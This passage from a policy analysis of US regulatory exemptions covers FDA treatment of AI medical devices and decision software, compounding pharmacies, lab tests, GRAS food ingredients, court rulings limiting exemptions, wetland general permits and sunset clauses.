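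*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much smaller after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether the software came with hardware. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with heavily overlapping ranges of uncertainty. They may have adjusted for too much, since they included reported malfunctions, which poor testing could have caused. The safest reading is that clinical testing probably helps, but nobody knows by how much.

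FDA refused Harrison.ai's request to widen the exemption further. The company, which makes AI for radiology, had asked FDA to exempt four types of image-reading software from 510(k) review when the manufacturer already had a clearance. It argued that US rules were burdensome and ill-suited to fast-changing AI, which led companies to offer American doctors limited versions of their products (AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*).

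In April 2026, FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review, as Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency reasoned that a company that has built one good program has not shown that it will build the next one well. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice errors. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right. FDA did suggest narrower relief, in which it approves a plan for future updates in advance so that the company need not file again for each one.

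### Pharmacies that became factories

Pharmacists have long mixed, or compounded, medicines for patients who cannot use a standard product, such as a child who needs a liquid or a person allergic to a dye. Nobody could run a clinical trial for every mixture. In 1997 Congress therefore exempted compounding from drug approval and factory quality standards, under section 503A of the drug law. The main conditions were that pharmacists work from prescriptions for individual patients and not regularly copy commercially available drugs.

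Some pharmacies grew into mass producers. The New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts shipped injectable drugs to clinics in many states. FDA had sent it a warning letter in 2006, but the agency's power over compounders was uncertain. The Supreme Court had struck down section 503A's limits on advertising in 2002, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest of the section survived.

In 2012 mold in the center's steroid injections caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis and other infections. By the government's count, more than 750 people fell ill and 64 died. A pharmacist who contaminates one prescription usually injures one patient, but the center's three contaminated lots contained more than 17,000 vials.

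Congress responded in 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. It removed section 503A's advertising limits, which settled that the rest of the section was in force, and created a second category called "outsourcing facilities", which may make large batches without individual prescriptions. In return they must register, meet factory quality standards, accept FDA inspections and report injuries. This was a sensible way to narrow the exemption, since it put more duties on the riskier activity. But registration is voluntary, so if a pharmacy grows without registering, enforcement still depends on someone noticing that it has broken the conditions of section 503A.

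Both groups face limits on copying approved drugs, but the limits loosen during a shortage because patients still need treatment when a manufacturer cannot supply it. In 2022, shortages began for two drugs used for diabetes and weight loss, semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound). The exception came to support a large national business in copies of some of the world's most popular drugs, when it might otherwise have helped hospitals through a few months without a generic injection.

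The exception ended when FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, then gave compounders short deadlines to stop, according to TechTarget's *FDA winds down GLP-1 compounding policies*. Compounders sued, arguing that the manufacturers still could not meet demand. An appeals court upheld FDA's decisions, the law firm Clark Hill reported. Unlike the governor's suspension of dam reviews, this exception depended on a fact that an agency could check, and FDA could end it without a new law.

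Some compounders then looked for another way to qualify. The law does not treat a drug as a copy if a prescriber decides that a change makes a significant difference for a particular patient, so some sellers began adding a vitamin to the weight-loss drug and calling the mixture personalized. *The Vitamin Alibi* (Pitts, 2026), an opinion article, calls this regulatory evasion. When the patient does not need the vitamin, it is a clear case of avoision. Compounding still does what Congress intended when a patient needs an unusual dose or cannot tolerate an ingredient, but officials cannot easily tell which kind of case they are looking at without reading individual prescriptions.

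FDA (2026) reminded compounders in April that they may not make copies "regularly or in inordinate amounts." Its guidance treats up to four prescriptions a month for a copy as acceptable. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reported that FDA had warned a major compounding pharmacy for exceeding the limit. Patients lose from this enforcement, since many had turned to the copies because they cost less. But high prices are a reason to change what people pay for approved drugs, and the shortage exception was not written to make drugs cheaper.

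In October 2026, by contrast, the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, said it would not act against pharmacies or doctors who compound a different group of drugs, six peptides that FDA has not approved. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some people take these six in the hope of healing injuries or slowing aging. The department's reasons were "significant interest" in the peptides and the lack of approved products, according to its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026).

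During a shortage, compounders copy a drug that FDA has already found safe and effective, whereas the argument for allowing the peptides was that no approved version existed. Supporters can reply that people were buying peptides anyway, often from sellers with no pharmacist, so licensed pharmacies may be safer. Lupkin (2026), in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*, noted that the small pharmacies covered by the policy may not be able to meet demand.

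The department called the policy interim, to apply while FDA decides by regulation which ingredients compounders may use. But NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026), a notice from a pharmacists' association, notes that the department set no end date. The department reserved the right to reconsider if safety problems appear, but ordinary compounding pharmacies generally have no federal duty to report injuries, so officials may be slow to learn of any.

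### Tests that laboratories make themselves

A test kit that a company sells to hospitals is a medical device. FDA long maintained that a test designed and used within a single laboratory is a device too, but for decades it chose not to enforce most device rules against such tests. It did so because in the 1970s these were mostly simple tests that specialists ran in small numbers for patients in their own hospitals. Laboratories replied that FDA had no authority over the tests, and that a separate 1988 law already regulated their work. That law mainly concerns whether a laboratory performs tests competently, and much less whether a result predicts a disease.

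The policy stayed in place as the tests changed. One laboratory can now analyze samples that doctors mail in from across the country, and the results may decide which cancer drug a patient gets. Theranos, whose founder a jury later convicted of fraud, relied on the same policy to sell unreliable finger-prick blood tests to the public.

FDA tried to narrow the exemption for more than a decade. It announced plans in 2010, published a draft in 2014 and shelved it after the 2016 election. A bill to create a new system failed in Congress in 2022. In May 2024 FDA issued a rule to phase out its enforcement discretion over four years, though it planned to leave most tests already on the market largely exempt. It estimated that the rule would cost laboratories more than $1 billion a year. Hospital laboratories warned that they would stop offering tests for rare diseases because those tests would never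 earn back the cost of a review.

A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, before its first stage took effect, ruling that a laboratory's test is a professional service and not a device. FDA did not appeal, and it removed the rule from its regulations that September. The attempt to narrow the exemption therefore strengthened it, because FDA could previously claim the power to end the exemption, and a court has now ruled that it never had that power.

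The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic are the best argument for the exemption for laboratories' own tests. Emergency rules required laboratories to get FDA's permission before using their own coronavirus tests. The government's test kits were faulty, and university laboratories that could have tested patients had to wait. FDA relaxed the requirement on February 29, 2020. The episode showed that review can lead to deaths as well as expense, but it is a stronger argument for fast exceptions in emergencies than for a general exemption for commercial cancer tests.

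### Software that advises doctors

In 2016 Congress decided that some medical software should not count as a device at all. Hospitals already used programs that reminded doctors of drug interactions or treatment guidelines, and software companies wanted assurance that FDA would not review every update. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software escapes the device rules if it meets four conditions:

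- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition is the reason for the exemption, because a doctor who can check the advice takes the place of FDA's review. In 2022 FDA read the conditions narrowly, saying, for example, that software generally did not qualify if it offered one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Developers complained that they had to make programs less useful by adding inferior options to avoid regulation.

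In January 2026, FDA issued guidance saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This corrected an absurdity, but a doctor who sees one answer may be less inclined to question it than a doctor who has to choose from a list, so the exemption now depends more on the fourth condition.

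Technology has also changed what that condition means. A program from 2016 might have cited the guideline it applied, which a doctor could look up. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. A doctor could check the explanation against the medical literature, but this takes time, and the software's main attraction is saving time.

Congress included a recapture clause, which withdraws an exemption when an activity's effect falls outside the reason for the exemption. FDA can bring a type of decision software back under the device rules if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. FDA does not seem to have used this power. To do so, it would have to make a formal finding about products it does not review and whose mistakes may leave few records.

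FDA has asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The Chamber also asked FDA to exclude from the framework any software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber is reading the statute correctly, so the boundary of the 2016 exemption will determine which products the framework covers, however well FDA designs it.

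### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

In 1958 Congress required companies to prove that new food additives were safe, and the law's Delaney clause barred any additive found to cause cancer. Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, a category known as GRAS, so that FDA would not spend years reviewing ingredients like vinegar. Experts could rely on long experience to judge ingredients in use before 1958, but for newer ones they needed the kind of scientific evidence that would support an approval.

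The statute does not require a company to ask FDA whether an ingredient qualifies. Many companies once petitioned FDA voluntarily, but it had to issue a regulation for each petition, which could take years. In 1997 FDA proposed a simpler system and began using it. A company could send a notice explaining why its ingredient was safe, and FDA would reply either that it had no questions or that the notice was inadequate. FDA argued that an easier process would persuade more companies to notify it and free its scientists for harder problems. It made the system final in 2016.

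Notice remained optional, so a company can hire its own experts, conclude that an ingredient is safe and start selling it without telling FDA. A company that does file a notice can ask FDA to stop reviewing it if problems arise. Researchers have estimated that about 1,000 substances entered the food supply without notice, but nobody can count them because companies did not report them to FDA.

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined 451 notices that companies did send. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety judgment in 22% of them, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13%, and a panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64%. No notice relied on experts chosen by an outside party. The law relies on what experts *generally* believe, and a panel chosen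 by one company is weak evidence of that. This does not show that the ingredients were unsafe, and manufacturers have strong reasons not to poison their customers.

In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest recalled a lentil product after hundreds of people reported illness, some of whom had their gallbladders removed. Investigators suspected tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. FDA had never evaluated its use in food. In 2024 the agency concluded that the flour did not meet the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) standard.

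Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told FDA in March 2025 to explore ending self-determination. FDA's regulatory agenda that year included a proposed rule that would require companies to notify FDA of GRAS substances. Companies have objected that Congress would have to act first, because the law excludes GRAS substances from the definition of a food additive and does not give FDA the power to require notices. They also warn that thousands of notices could cause delays at an agency that already has trouble keeping up. The legal objection is more serious, since the judge in Texas struck down the laboratory rule on a similar ground.

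A notice requirement might have prompted someone to ask about tara flour before the recall, but it would have done nothing about partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat. Companies had used these oils openly for decades as GRAS ingredients. FDA withdrew that status in 2015, after research had linked trans fat to heart disease. The government had estimated that removing the oils could prevent up to 7,000 deaths a year, far more harm than anyone has traced to an undisclosed ingredient. To catch a case like that, FDA would have to recheck old exemptions as evidence accumulates, including well-known ones.

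## When do courts stop an exemption from growing?

When US courts strike down an exemption, they usually do so because an agency has stretched it past what the statute's words allow or has too little evidence that the exempt class is harmless. Courts rarely interfere when Congress widens an exemption, and many other cases never reach a judge.

### Trivial matters

An agency can sometimes exempt trivial matters even if the statute mentions no exemption. The leading case is Alabama Power v. Costle, decided in 1979 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations. The Clean Air Act required large new sources of pollution in clean-air areas to get a permit before construction. EPA excused facilities from most of the review if they would emit less than 50 tons of each pollutant a year. It expected about 2,400 applications from them and thought the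 cost of handling these would far outweigh the small reduction in pollution.

The court ruled that an agency has no general power to exempt a class because the costs of a duty exceed its benefits. It accepted two narrower grounds for exemption. An agency can claim administrative necessity when it lacks the time and staff to do the whole job, and it can invoke the de minimis doctrine when regulation would achieve little or nothing. The agency has to prove that its case qualifies, but judges will presume that the de minimis doctrine is available unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid."

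In the terms of the earlier cost-benefit test, Alabama Power lets an agency exempt a class on its own authority when *f* × *h*, the harm a review would avert, is close to zero. If *f* × *h* is substantial but less than the review's cost *c*, the agency needs permission from Congress.

EPA wanted the 50-ton exemption partly because it had interpreted the duty too broadly. It counted what a facility would emit with its pollution controls turned off, so the heating plant of a large high school could count as a major source even if it emitted less than a ton a year. The court told EPA to count emissions after controls, which removed the small facilities from the program and made the exemption almost unnecessary.

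Agencies win some of these cases. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let EPA exempt small sources of particle pollution around Phoenix, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ober v. Whitman* (2001).

### The ban on cancer-causing additives

The Delaney clauses rigidly bar food and color additives found to cause cancer in people or animals. In August 1986 FDA nevertheless approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and said it would generally treat any risk below one in a million the same way.

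If all of the roughly 240 million Americans alive then had faced the worst-case risk, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange dye probably none.

The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance." The judges accepted FDA's figures and agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days would give a person a one-in-a-million risk of liver cancer. But Congress had left FDA no choice once tests showed that a dye caused cancer, although it had told the agency to weigh factors such as exposure for other hazards. In 1960 a House committee had considered letting officials approve minute amounts of a carcinogen and had rejected the idea. The health secretary had told the committee that nobody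 knew how to set a safe dose, and that the government would come back to Congress if scientists found a way.

The judges admitted that the strict reading could make people less safe. A company that could not use a dye with a 1-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one with a 1-in-10-million risk of some other toxic effect.

EPA made a similar argument for pesticides. In 1988 it listed four widely used pesticides as carcinogens but kept allowing their residues in certain processed foods, such as raisins, because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit overruled EPA in *Les v. Reilly* (1992, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter). Representative James Delaney, who had said that the door to carcinogens "should be slammed shut and locked," had proposed his clause after FDA approved small residues of a carcinogenic pesticide in food.

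EPA raised the serious objection that a strict ban could remove one pesticide and leave a more dangerous one on the market. The ban applied when processing concentrated a residue above the level allowed in the raw crop, which has little to do with how likely the residue is to cause cancer. The ban also affected raw food because EPA's policy, as GAO described it, was to cancel the raw-food limit for any pesticide that could not get a processed-food limit. The judges replied, "If there is to be a change, it is for Congress to direct." The Supreme Court let the decision stand, and the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* quoted an industry leader who called the clause "outmoded."

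In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed without a dissenting vote, Congress left the Delaney clause's words alone but changed the definition of a food additive to exclude pesticide residues. Residues in raw and processed foods now had to meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, usually with an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children. EPA also had to recheck nearly 10,000 existing residue limits within ten years.

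The new standard was looser for carcinogens in processed food but stricter for many other residues. EPA eventually recommended revoking about 3,200 of the old limits, although many covered uses that manufacturers had already given up. On balance, the change was probably a correction. The ban's text had held up against two agencies for decades, but Congress changed it within four years of the pesticide ruling. Congress traded the ban for new protections, which neither court could have done.

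### Old power plants and the word "any"

In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, which requires owners of new power plants to get a permit and install modern pollution controls. It grandfathered existing plants. Their owners needed a permit only if they made a "modification", which the Clean Air Act defines as "any physical change" that increases emissions. Congress expected every old plant to eventually add controls or close, according to GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012). But 1,485 generating units that had started operating by 1978 were still running in 2010.

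| Fossil-fuel generating units in 2010 | Started by 1978 | Started later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of electricity | 45% | 55% |
| Share of sulfur dioxide | 75% | 25% |
| Share of nitrogen oxides | 64% | 36% |
| Coal units with sulfur dioxide controls | 26% | 63% |

Part of the gap comes from fuel, since coal produced 93% of the older units' electricity and newer units burned more natural gas. But the difference in controls among coal units is large, as one would expect if owners had good reason to avoid a permit.

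Many owners kept old plants running by replacing worn parts. Since 1974, EPA had let them do "routine maintenance, repair and replacement", such as changing a valve, without a permit. It decided case by case what was routine, considering the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. In the 1980s Wisconsin Electric planned to renovate its aging Port Washington plant to run for many more years. EPA (1988) told the company that this looked like a "substantial and nonroutine renewal". An appeals court agreed that the $70.5 million project was not routine, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990).

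Replacing a part with an identical one can still increase pollution. If a coal unit runs only 6,000 hours a year because it often breaks down, and new tubes let it run 7,200, it emits 20% more a year while burning coal at the same hourly rate.

In *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Non-Attainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2003), EPA replaced much of the case-by-case judgment with a cost threshold. An owner could swap a component for an equivalent one without a permit if it cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole unit and did not change the unit's basic design or push it over its existing emission limits. On a unit that would cost $400 million to replace, the owner could install an $80 million component even if emissions rose within those limits.

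EPA argued that the old approach left owners uncertain. An owner could wait months for a ruling, go ahead and risk large fines, or keep patching the old part, which might be less safe and waste fuel. A clear number would have reduced these problems. But 20% was far above what most people would call routine, and an owner could have rebuilt much of a plant through a series of separate projects.

The D.C. Circuit blocked the rule two days before it was due to take effect and struck it down in March 2006, in *New York v. Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA argued that "physical change" was ambiguous, so it could decide which replacements were changes, and "any" would then apply only to those. The court answered that this reading gave "any" no effect, and that Congress did not have to add superfluous words to stop an agency from ignoring one it had used. Congress had already limited the phrase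 to changes that increase emissions, and EPA could not add a limit of its own.

EPA had moved away from the de minimis doctrine while drafting the rule, probably because it is hard to call an $80 million component trivial. The court left in place the older exemption for routine maintenance, which rests on that doctrine. The ruling therefore stopped the exemption from growing but did not make it clearer.

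EPA has since tried to loosen another part of the program. In May 2026 it proposed letting owners build parts of a plant that do not emit pollution before they get a permit (EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*). This would save time on projects that would be approved anyway, but it could also make officials reluctant to refuse a permit to a company that has already put up the buildings.

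### Evidence for an exclusion

Lawsuits over categorical exclusions often depend on the evidence that the excluded actions are normally harmless. In 2003 the Forest Service created an exclusion for reducing wildfire risk that covered thinning trees on up to 1,000 acres and deliberate burning on up to 4,500 acres. The agency said that data from about 2,500 past projects supported it.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the Forest Service's exclusion in Sierra Club v. Bosworth (2007) because the agency had decided to create it before collecting the data. The agency also had not studied the combined effect of many projects in the same forest, or limited how many there could be or how close together. The court ordered the exclusion suspended until the agency did an adequate study.

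An agency would have a better chance today. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, about an 88-mile railroad that would carry crude oil from a remote part of Utah. The federal rail board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit faulted it for not examining the extra drilling and refining that the railroad would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference about what to study and in how much detail, and said that a flaw in a statement does not necessarily justify canceling the project.

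Seven County concerned a full impact statement, and the justices did not discuss how much evidence an exclusion needs. Agencies will certainly cite it, since whether a class of projects is harmless is the kind of factual judgment that the Court told judges to respect. The Forest Service might still lose because of the order in which it acted. Its failure to study combined effects would be harder to challenge, because the 2023 definition of an exclusion no longer mentions them. But judges can still rule against agencies after Seven County, as one did in February 2026 over the Wyoming oil-field study.

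Judges cannot ask Congress for such evidence when it writes an exclusion into law. Congress can also declare that the environmental law does not apply, without writing an exclusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that it did so for certain microchip factories whose construction began before 2025.

### The end of deference on what statutes mean

Starting in 1984, courts following the Chevron doctrine accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Seven County does not conflict with Loper Bright, because it concerns an agency's factual and policy choices.

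Loper Bright makes it harder for an agency to widen an exemption by reinterpreting a word, as EPA tried to do with "physical change". It makes narrowing one just as hard, and the Texas judge who struck down FDA's rule on laboratory tests relied on it. Exemptions will therefore tend to stay where judges think Congress put them, which protects the wider version if an exemption has already drifted.

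Congress can still let an agency choose the size of an exemption, as it did with the threshold for swap dealers. Judges would probably let the CFTC pick any sensible figure, so the size of that exemption depends more on the agency's leaders than on the courts.

Even before 2024, agencies had little room to change a number in a statute. When EPA began regulating greenhouse gases, it found that the Clean Air Act's permit thresholds of 100 and 250 tons a year would cover huge numbers of ordinary buildings, because burning fuel releases so much carbon dioxide. Applications for construction permits would have risen from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, so EPA raised the thresholds for these gases to as much as 100,000 tons. In Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency cannot rewrite a number that Congress chose.

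EPA lost its exemption, but the Court also narrowed the permit requirement, so the agency did not face 82,000 applicants. The Court ruled that greenhouse gases alone do not trigger the requirement, although plants that need a permit for other pollutants may still have to control greenhouse gases.

### How generously to read an exemption

In many cases, courts decide whether a particular person or product fits an exemption whose validity nobody disputes. US courts used to interpret exemptions narrowly under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in Encino Motorcars v. Navarro (2018), ruling five to four that car dealerships did not owe overtime to employees who advise customers about repairs. The majority said that exemptions deserve a "fair reading" because they are as much a part of the law as the duty to pay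 overtime.

In EMD Sales v. Carrera (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer must prove an exemption applies only by the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. A lower court had required clear and convincing evidence. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a worker's job fits the exemption, the employer now wins, though it would have lost under the stricter standard. The employer still has the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

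A fair reading can widen an exemption as well as preserve it. Congress let small refineries ask EPA for an "extension" of their exemption from renewable-fuel duties. A lower court ruled that a refinery whose exemption had lapsed had nothing left to extend. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2021, noting that a student may ask for an extension on a paper after the deadline. Both readings are ordinary English, so a rule that exemptions be read narrowly would probably have favored the renewable-fuel producers.

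The Court of Justice of the European Union reads exceptions to a general duty strictly. In 1999 it decided a case about the airport at Bolzano, in northern Italy, which had both military and civilian uses. Projects that serve national defense were exempt from environmental assessment, but the court said the exemption covered only projects that mainly serve defense, so an airport used mostly for commercial flights had to be assessed.

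In another 1999 case, the court ruled against Ireland for exempting projects such as peat extraction on the basis of size alone. Ireland had ignored their location and had not made sure that small projects would be assessed if their combined effects were likely to be significant. A European court would probably have taken the same view of the three hundred farm ponds.

The argument for a fair reading is that legislators often have to grant an exemption to get a law passed, so a judge who narrows it gives the law's supporters more than they won. The argument for a strict reading is that firms are usually better organized than the people a safety law protects, both in the legislature and afterward, and strict reading offsets some of that advantage. The European rule of strict reading seems better suited to safety laws, provided that judges do not read an exemption so strictly that it covers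 nothing. Either rule matters only when the text is unclear, so neither would have helped against the fixed $1 million wealth line for investors, whose meaning is clear.

### What courts do not reach

Judges usually will not order an agency to enforce a duty. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners facing execution asked FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency's refusal to enforce is normally not a matter for the courts, because the agency has to decide how to spend limited resources. Courts make exceptions for policies that cover a whole class. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck down FDA's decision to let e-cigarettes stay on sale for years without review. The judge also set a deadline for applications.

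Red No. 3, a dye used in candy, went a long time without such a ruling. FDA banned it from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused cancer in rats. The Delaney clause, one of the strictest provisions in American safety law, required a ban in food too, but FDA did not impose one until January 2025, after advocacy groups had petitioned the agency. The delay may have harmed nobody, since FDA said that the way the dye causes cancer in rats does not occur in humans.

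Courts also cannot review a use of an exemption that nobody knows about. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2012) reports that power plant owners decide for themselves whether a project is routine, often with no official check. EPA investigated 831 generating units by working through years of construction and emissions records, and alleged violations at 467. These were allegations, and courts sometimes disagreed with EPA about particular units. Still, settlements covering 263 units required about $12.8 billion worth of pollution controls. GAO recommended that EPA consider a central record of the permits, which would make missing ones easier to spot, but EPA did not do it.

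A person who sues in federal court must also have standing, which means a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. In 2003 the Forest Service exempted small projects, including timber sales of up to 250 acres after fires, from its usual public notice, comment and appeal process. Environmental groups challenged the exemption together with one timber sale in California, then settled the dispute over the sale. In Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the groups no longer had standing, because they could not name a member whom another specific project was about to harm. The dissenters thought it obvious that some of the groups' hundreds of thousands of members would visit the affected forests. An exemption from public notice makes standing harder to prove, since people may not learn about a project in time to show that it will affect them.

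Even a successful lawsuit can come late. Environmental groups asked EPA in 1999 to end its 1973 exemption for ships' discharges. A federal judge ruled in 2005 that the exemption had been unlawful from the start, and an appeals court agreed in 2008. Ships began to need permits that winter, about twenty years after scientists first found zebra mussels in the Great Lakes.

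## Which built-in limits have held, and which have failed?

Lawsuits are slow, and a judge can do little about an exemption whose wording is clear, so legislators have written limits into many exemptions from the start. Eight kinds of limit are common, and each tends to fail in a different way.

| Device | How it limits an exemption | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The exemption ends unless someone renews it | Officials renew it as a matter of routine |
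| Cap on size | Only small projects, shipments or firms qualify | Owners split large ones, or legislators raise the cap |
| Cap on the combined total | All uses together must stay below a limit | Officials restart the count or keep several counts |
| Recapture clause | An activity loses its exemption if its purpose or effect changes | Nobody notices the change |
| Indexing | The threshold follows prices or another measure | Legislators choose an index that grows too fast |
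| Public register | Outsiders can see who has used the exemption | Officials start it late or leave uses out |
| Burden of proof on the claimant | The person who wants the exemption has to show that it applies | Officials accept the claim without checking |
| Mandatory review | Officials have to re-examine the exemption on a schedule | They can finish the review and change nothing |

### Permits for filling wetlands

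The Clean Water Act requires a permit to put soil or other fill into wetlands, streams and other protected waters. For an individual permit, the Army Corps of Engineers studies each project separately, which took an average of 253 days in fiscal 2024, according to the Corps' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). In 1977 the Corps began issuing general permits for whole categories of activity, and Congress wrote the practice into law that year. An owner whose project fits a general permit can start with little or no review. The general permit is in effect an exemption from individual study, though the owner must still follow conditions such as controlling erosion.

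Congress limited general permits to five years and allowed the Corps to issue them only for similar activities whose adverse effects are minimal, both separately and cumulatively.

Permit 26 was the most disputed general permit for more than twenty years. It covered small streams near their source and waters with no link to a river system. Most general permits cover one kind of work, such as repairing a dock, but a developer could use Permit 26 for almost anything. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Final Notice of Issuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2000) describes how the permit's limits tightened.

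| Year | Largest loss of water or wetland allowed | Owner had to notify the Corps above |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | No limit | No notice required |
| 1984 | 10 acres | 1 acre |
| 1996 | 3 acres | 1/3 acre |
| 2000 (replacement permits) | 1/2 acre for most | 1/10 acre for most |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Permits for Wetlands Projects*, environmentalists complained that Permit 26 destroyed a lot of wetland, and landowners and developers complained when it was cut back in 1996. The Federal Highway Administration told highway agencies that the new 3-acre limit alone might dramatically reduce their use of the permit.

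In December 1996 the Corps renewed Permit 26 for only two years and said it would replace it with permits for specific activities. It then postponed the expiry date four times, so the permit lasted about three and a half years. Eleven new or revised permits replaced it in June 2000, covering many of the same activities under lower limits. An early version of these permits would have sent about 4,400 more projects a year to individual review and cost applicants an estimated $46 million a year. The Corps received more than 1,700 comments, most of them hostile, and settled on a version that cost about $20 million.

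This is one of the better examples of an exemption that narrowed without a famous disaster. The expiry date probably helped, because the Corps had to defend the permit again every few years. But the pressure came from environmental groups. If nobody had objected, the Corps could have renewed the permit unchanged.

Renewal has mostly been routine since then. In January 2026, after a 30-day comment period, the Corps renewed 56 of its 57 general permits until March 2031 and added one for projects that help fish get past barriers. It reported no major changes from 2021 in *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits* (2026). The half-acre limit remains, and permit number 26 is still marked "Reserved." The Corps dropped only the permit for fish farms, which a federal judge had already ruled unlawful.

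Renewal can also loosen a permit. In 2000 the Corps limited four of the replacement permits to half an acre and 300 feet of stream bed. In 2021 it removed the 300-foot limit, which officials could already waive for streams that do not flow all year. The half-acre limit remains, but it lets an owner fill 4,356 feet of a stream that is 5 feet wide, more than fourteen times the old length limit. The owner must still notify the Corps before starting such a project, and the Corps can require an individual permit.

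Owners of long projects can get around the size limit without breaking any rule. The Corps treats "separate and distant" crossings of one pipeline or power line as potentially separate projects, and in 2026 it again declined to define the phrase, according to Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026). A pipeline with forty crossings that each destroy 0.4 acres could destroy 16 acres without exceeding the half-acre limit. This has some logic, since crossings in different river basins do not add up to one injury. The local Corps engineer is also supposed to consider the crossings' combined effect before approving them.

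The Corps applies the cap on cumulative effects to one general permit at a time, counting only losses during that permit's current term of five years or less. It treats losses from earlier terms as part of the area's existing condition. Suppose a region has 10,000 acres of wetland, and owners using one permit destroy 50 acres, a seemingly minimal 0.5%, in each term. After ten terms, they would have destroyed 500 acres, or half the wetland if owners used ten permits at that rate. Actual losses would be smaller, because the Corps often makes owners restore or create wetlands to compensate. The Corps also tells its engineers to judge new losses against the area's condition, so an engineer could decide that a badly damaged region can't absorb any more, but the engineer doesn't have to decide this at any particular number of acres.

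The Supreme Court has meanwhile narrowed the Clean Water Act so that it no longer covers many of the waters once under Permit 26. In 2001 the Court limited the Corps's power over isolated ponds, and in Sackett v. EPA (2023) it ruled that the act protects only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger, relatively permanent waters. Owners can now fill many isolated wetlands without a federal permit, so the half-acre limit does not apply there.

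### Do expiry dates lead to real review?

Most research on expiry dates, or sunset clauses, concerns state agencies and tax breaks. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Under these laws an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a third of these states had since repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its law and has abolished or merged dozens of agencies. A permanent staff studies each agency, usually every twelve years, and reports to legislators before the vote.

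Many sunset laws were aimed at state boards that license occupations, and those boards have rarely closed for good. Thornton and Timmons, in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), found only eight cases in forty years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. This is only indirect evidence about exemptions, because licensing boards impose duties rather than lift them. But it suggests that people who benefit from a rule will defend it when it is due to expire, and people who benefit from an exemption have the same motive.

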